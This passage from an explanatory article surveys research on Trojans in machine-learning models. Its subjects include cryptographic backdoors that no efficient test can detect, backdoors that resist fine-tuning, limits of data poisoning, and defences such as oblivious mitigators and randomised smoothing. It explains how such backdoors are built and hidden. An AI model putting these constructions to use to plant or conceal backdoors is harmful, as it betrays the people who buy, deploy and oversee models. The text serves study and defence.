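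It is less suited to a Trojan with a meaningful trigger and an equally natural output. Insecure code or a hostile but fluent description of a politician can consist entirely of tokens to which a clean model would assign a reasonable probability. The reference model must also be free of the same Trojan, which is uncertain if both models were trained on the same poisoned web pages.

Vision-language models show a similar weakness. The OrthoPurify experiments tested PurMM and CleanSight, two defences that act while the model is in use. Both reduced the ASR of a BadNets patch to 0%. Against TrojVLM, which inserts the target phrase into an otherwise normal description, PurMM left an ASR of 50% and CleanSight left 12%. OrthoPurify's one-off repair took less total computation than PurMM after 16 queries and less than CleanSight after 68.

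## Can any of the strategies be proved to work?

The evidence for these defences so far comes from experiments, and later attacks have beaten many of the defences. A mathematical proof could cover every attack of a certain kind, including ones nobody has tried. Theorists have proved that some Trojans are practically impossible to detect, but also that a defender can sometimes remove a Trojan without detecting it.

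### Trojans that no efficient test can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly sells applicants advice on which digits of their application to change so that the bank approves the loan. The researchers prove that the company can hide such a Trojan from every efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proofs assume that certain problems underlying modern cryptography are hard to solve. The two main constructions differ in how much the bank may see.

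If the bank has only black-box access, the company can add a check for a digital signature to any classifier. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone can verify with a public key. The altered classifier treats most of the application as the message and a few minor digits as a possible signature. It approves the loan if the signature is valid and otherwise gives its normal answer. Without the key, the bank can't find an application on which the altered and original classifiers differ. In this version, reading the code would reveal the signature check but not a valid signature. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the construction to image classifiers and reports considerable overhead.

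The other construction works even if the bank has white-box access and the training data. It applies to "random Fourier features", a kind of network with one hidden layer:

- score of x = sum over all neurons of w × cos(2π(g · x + b))

The sign of the score determines the class. In honest training, g and b are random numbers that never change, and only the weights w are learned. The attacker changes only how g and b are generated. They still look random, but adding one secret pattern to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, reversing its sign. A score of 3.2 becomes roughly −3.2. Distinguishing these numbers from honest ones would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is hard. The paper gives a similar construction for one-layer networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, as h does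 in the toy network.

The secret pattern is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version to get the pattern, then reuse it. Signatures don't have this weakness, because each is valid for only one message.

### What undetectable Trojans mean for each strategy

Trigger-based reversing is the strategy most directly affected. Finding a trigger for the signature Trojan would mean forging a signature, so no efficient search can succeed, however flexibly it describes triggers.

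A search might find a pattern that reverses the Fourier network's answers, but this would not show that the network had a Trojan. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work better than the attacker's. Because no efficient test can tell networks with a Trojan from clean ones, the same search would also succeed on clean networks.

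Model correction doesn't have to find the trigger, so it might still remove a Trojan that nobody can detect. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning can't be relied on. An attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that has one extra layer, gives identical outputs and never changes under gradient descent, because every gradient is zero for every loss function, just as the gradients for h are zero on clean images. A defender would probably notice that training had no effect and could then try another kind of repair.

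Input bypassing can defeat the simplest signature Trojan. If the signature is in the last digits of the loan amount, rounding every amount to the nearest thousand destroys it. The attacker can respond with an error-correcting code, which lets a message survive some damage. The signature then still works as long as the cleaner changes the input much less than the attacker does.

### Why poisoned data can't hide a Trojan this well

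Both constructions require control over the model's code or the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for Trojans that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples, a group that includes most dirty-label attacks.

Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggered, and labels 1,000 training examples according to it. If the attack works, the trained model responds differently to triggered and untriggered inputs, so it has learned the rule from those 1,000 examples. A defender with 1,000 examples labelled by the same rule could run the same training and learn it too. So if the rule is too hard for any efficient defender to learn, training can't plant it in a model either.

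Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule became more accurate together. When learning the rule was as hard as a known cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance accuracy.

The defender in this proof has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which most real defenders lack. They might get some by investigating an attack that has already happened. Kaneko also used labels from an existing trigger inversion method. These were good enough for moderately complex rules, but more examples were needed as the rules became more complex. The result is encouraging for trigger recovery after poisoning, but it doesn't guarantee that a search will find the trigger.

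### Removing a Trojan without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare the defence in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The defence uses random self-reduction, a technique from the 1980s that replaces one question with several random ones whose answers determine the original answer.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find 30 + 40 without asking the program that question, the user picks a random number, say 80. The program computes 30 + 80 = 10 and 40 − 80 = 60, and then 10 + 60 = 70. A wrong answer to 30 + 40 therefore does no harm. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes other errors unlikely to matter.

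The paper defines two kinds of defence, both of which can query the suspect model and use trusted labelled examples:

- A global mitigator outputs a complete new function that can answer any input.
- A local mitigator takes one input and outputs only the answer for that input.

Either kind of defence is secure if its output is essentially the same as that of a procedure the attacker could not influence. It must also be accurate and use fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the defender could train a new one instead.

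A global mitigator resembles model correction because the defender ends up with a clean model, but it builds a new function from queries, without reading or editing the old weights. A local mitigator resembles input bypassing because the Trojan stays in the model and every query requires extra computation. However, an input cleaner passes an altered version of the user's input to the model, while a local mitigator queries the model on other inputs drawn at random, so it doesn't matter how well a trigger would survive cleaning.

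### The global mitigator

The global mitigator works on functions whose inputs are all +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of its inputs, for example

- 0.6 × x₁ + 0.3 × x₂ × x₅

A function is "Fourier-heavy" if each of its Fourier weights is either zero or at least a chosen minimum size. Small decision trees are Fourier-heavy. If the minimum is 0.3, the theorem requires the true labels to be within a mean squared error of 0.0025 of a Fourier-heavy function, and the suspect model to be within the same error of the true labels. It also requires all combinations of inputs to be equally likely.

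Under these conditions, no weight in the suspect model can differ from its true value by more than 0.1, so products that belong in the function keep weights of at least 0.2, while the rest have weights of at most 0.1. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm queries the model to find the products with large weights. The resulting list is almost certain to be the same whatever Trojan the attacker chose.

The mitigator then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from the trusted examples. The attacker can't influence the result because the suspect model contributed only the list. The list still helps, because finding the right products from labelled examples alone can take much longer.

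### The local mitigator, worked through with numbers

The simplest local mitigator is for models that predict a number. It assumes that the true answers lie close to a linear function and that inputs are spread evenly over a convex region (one without holes or dents). The suspect model must be accurate on at least 99% of inputs, but the attacker may choose where the model fails and which input the user asks about.

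Suppose the input x is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is 2x + 1. The Trojan makes the model answer 9 whenever x is between 0.295 and 0.305, which is 1% of the range. The user wants the answer for 0.3, which should be 1.6. The mitigator works as follows:

1. Pick a random point in the whole range, say 0.8. The model answers 2.6.
2. Pick another random point between 0.3 and the end of the range on the same side, say 0.5. The model answers 2.0.
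3. Draw a straight line through the two answers and extend it to 0.3. Its slope is (2.6 − 2.0) ÷ (0.8 − 0.5) = 2, so the estimate is 2.0 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6.
4. Repeat with new points, ignore pairs that are too close together, and take the median of the estimates.

Each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, so it has a 1% chance of activating the Trojan. If the second point were 0.302, the model would answer 9 and the estimate would be about 9.03. But if five rounds gave 1.6, 1.6, 9.03, 1.6 and 1.6, the median would still be 1.6. The probability of a wrong median falls exponentially as the number of rounds increases. The method needs no labelled examples beyond the few used to check the model's accuracy.

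Small errors in the model are a bigger problem. If the model answered 2.61 and 1.99 instead of 2.6 and 2.0, the estimate would be about 1.577, so errors of 0.01 would become an error of 0.023. The errors grow more as the number of inputs increases, because random points in a high-dimensional region tend to be far from the user's input but at similar distances from it. With n inputs, the theorem requires the model to be 20n times as accurate as the answer the user wants. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, n is 3,072, so an answer accurate to within 0.1 would require a model accurate to within about 0.0000016.

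Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reduce this growth in a version that uses labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the true labels is symmetric and rarely large. They also extend the method from linear functions to polynomials, but this requires a much more accurate model. For a quadratic function of only ten inputs, their bound requires the model to be about 41 million times as accurate as the final answer.

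### What randomised smoothing guarantees

A certified defence guarantees that no change smaller than a stated size can alter the model's answer for a particular input. Randomised smoothing, a form of input bypassing, does this by adding random noise to many copies of the input and combining the answers.

With two classes and normally distributed noise, a standard result gives the size of the guarantee:

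- certified distance = standard deviation of the noise × z

Here z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the winning class's share of the votes. A share of 84% gives a z of 1, and 97.7% gives 2. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels.

If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to a clean A image in the toy network, about 97% of the noisy copies still produce A. This gives a z of 1.9 and a certified distance of 0.95. Lighting both corners moves the image by √2, or 1.41, so the guarantee doesn't cover the trigger. With both corners lit, about 82% of the noisy copies produce B, and the attack succeeds. Doubling the noise doesn't help, because it lowers A's share on the clean image to about 80% and slightly reduces the certified distance.

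A certified distance of 0.95 covers some triggers that affect a whole image but not some small patches. Changing all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 0.01 moves the image by only 0.55. Putting a white patch of 2 by 2 pixels on a black background moves the image by about 3.5.

Researchers summarise these guarantees as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that holds up to a chosen distance. On clear A and B images, the smoothed toy network has a certified accuracy of 100% at a distance of 0.9, but its Trojan still works. High certified accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network has no Trojan.

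Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that smoothing makes nearby inputs receive similar answers even if the attacker designed the whole network. Smoothing takes only a fixed number of queries, but its answers stay accurate only if the true labels also change gradually. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and increasing the noise to cover it can make the network useless on ordinary inputs.

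Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues go further and argue that smoothing is ineffective against a malicious trainer, who can corrupt all the answers around a chosen input. In the linear example, noise that moved 0.3 to 0.302 would leave it inside the Trojan's range, and the model would still answer 9. The two papers are compatible, because similar answers to nearby inputs can all be wrong. Smoothing can protect against someone who slightly alters an input to change its answer, but not against a secret list of people whom the model always treats differently.

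### How close the proofs are to real networks

The proofs about attacks cover networks more like modern ones than the proofs about defences do. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the white-box result from 2022 covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. The 2026 paper extends the approach to trained image classifiers with several layers. Other theorists have proved results for arbitrary networks and language models using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can tell how it works. But obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use, and in that proof even the models without a backdoor have to contain obfuscated programs.

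Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for some deep networks. Even a test with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the altered network from an unaltered one. The proof requires the first layer to compress its input using fixed random weights, and the later layers to neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs. The secret lets the attacker make two very different inputs produce almost the same output but, unlike an ordinary Trojan, doesn't let the attacker choose a target label.

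Proofs that a defence works rely on knowing what kind of function gives the correct answers. Photographs are not spread evenly over a convex region, and there is no known simple formula for telling whether one shows a cat. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They also prove that some functions have so little structure that removing a Trojan is no easier than learning the function again. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attackers whose Trojan must work for a randomly chosen trigger. It finds that defence can be easier than learning, but is impossible for classes of functions complex enough to support obfuscation.

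None of these theorems guarantees that fine-tuning, trigger inversion or image purification will work on the deep networks in earlier sections. A buyer may get a stronger guarantee by checking the training itself. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest requiring the company to prove that it ran an agreed training program correctly. The buyer would also have to supply the random numbers or verify how the company generated them, because the Fourier Trojan is hidden in those numbers. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training alone. This approach also works only if the buyer already knows which program to run, and many buyers hire an outside company because they lack that knowledge.
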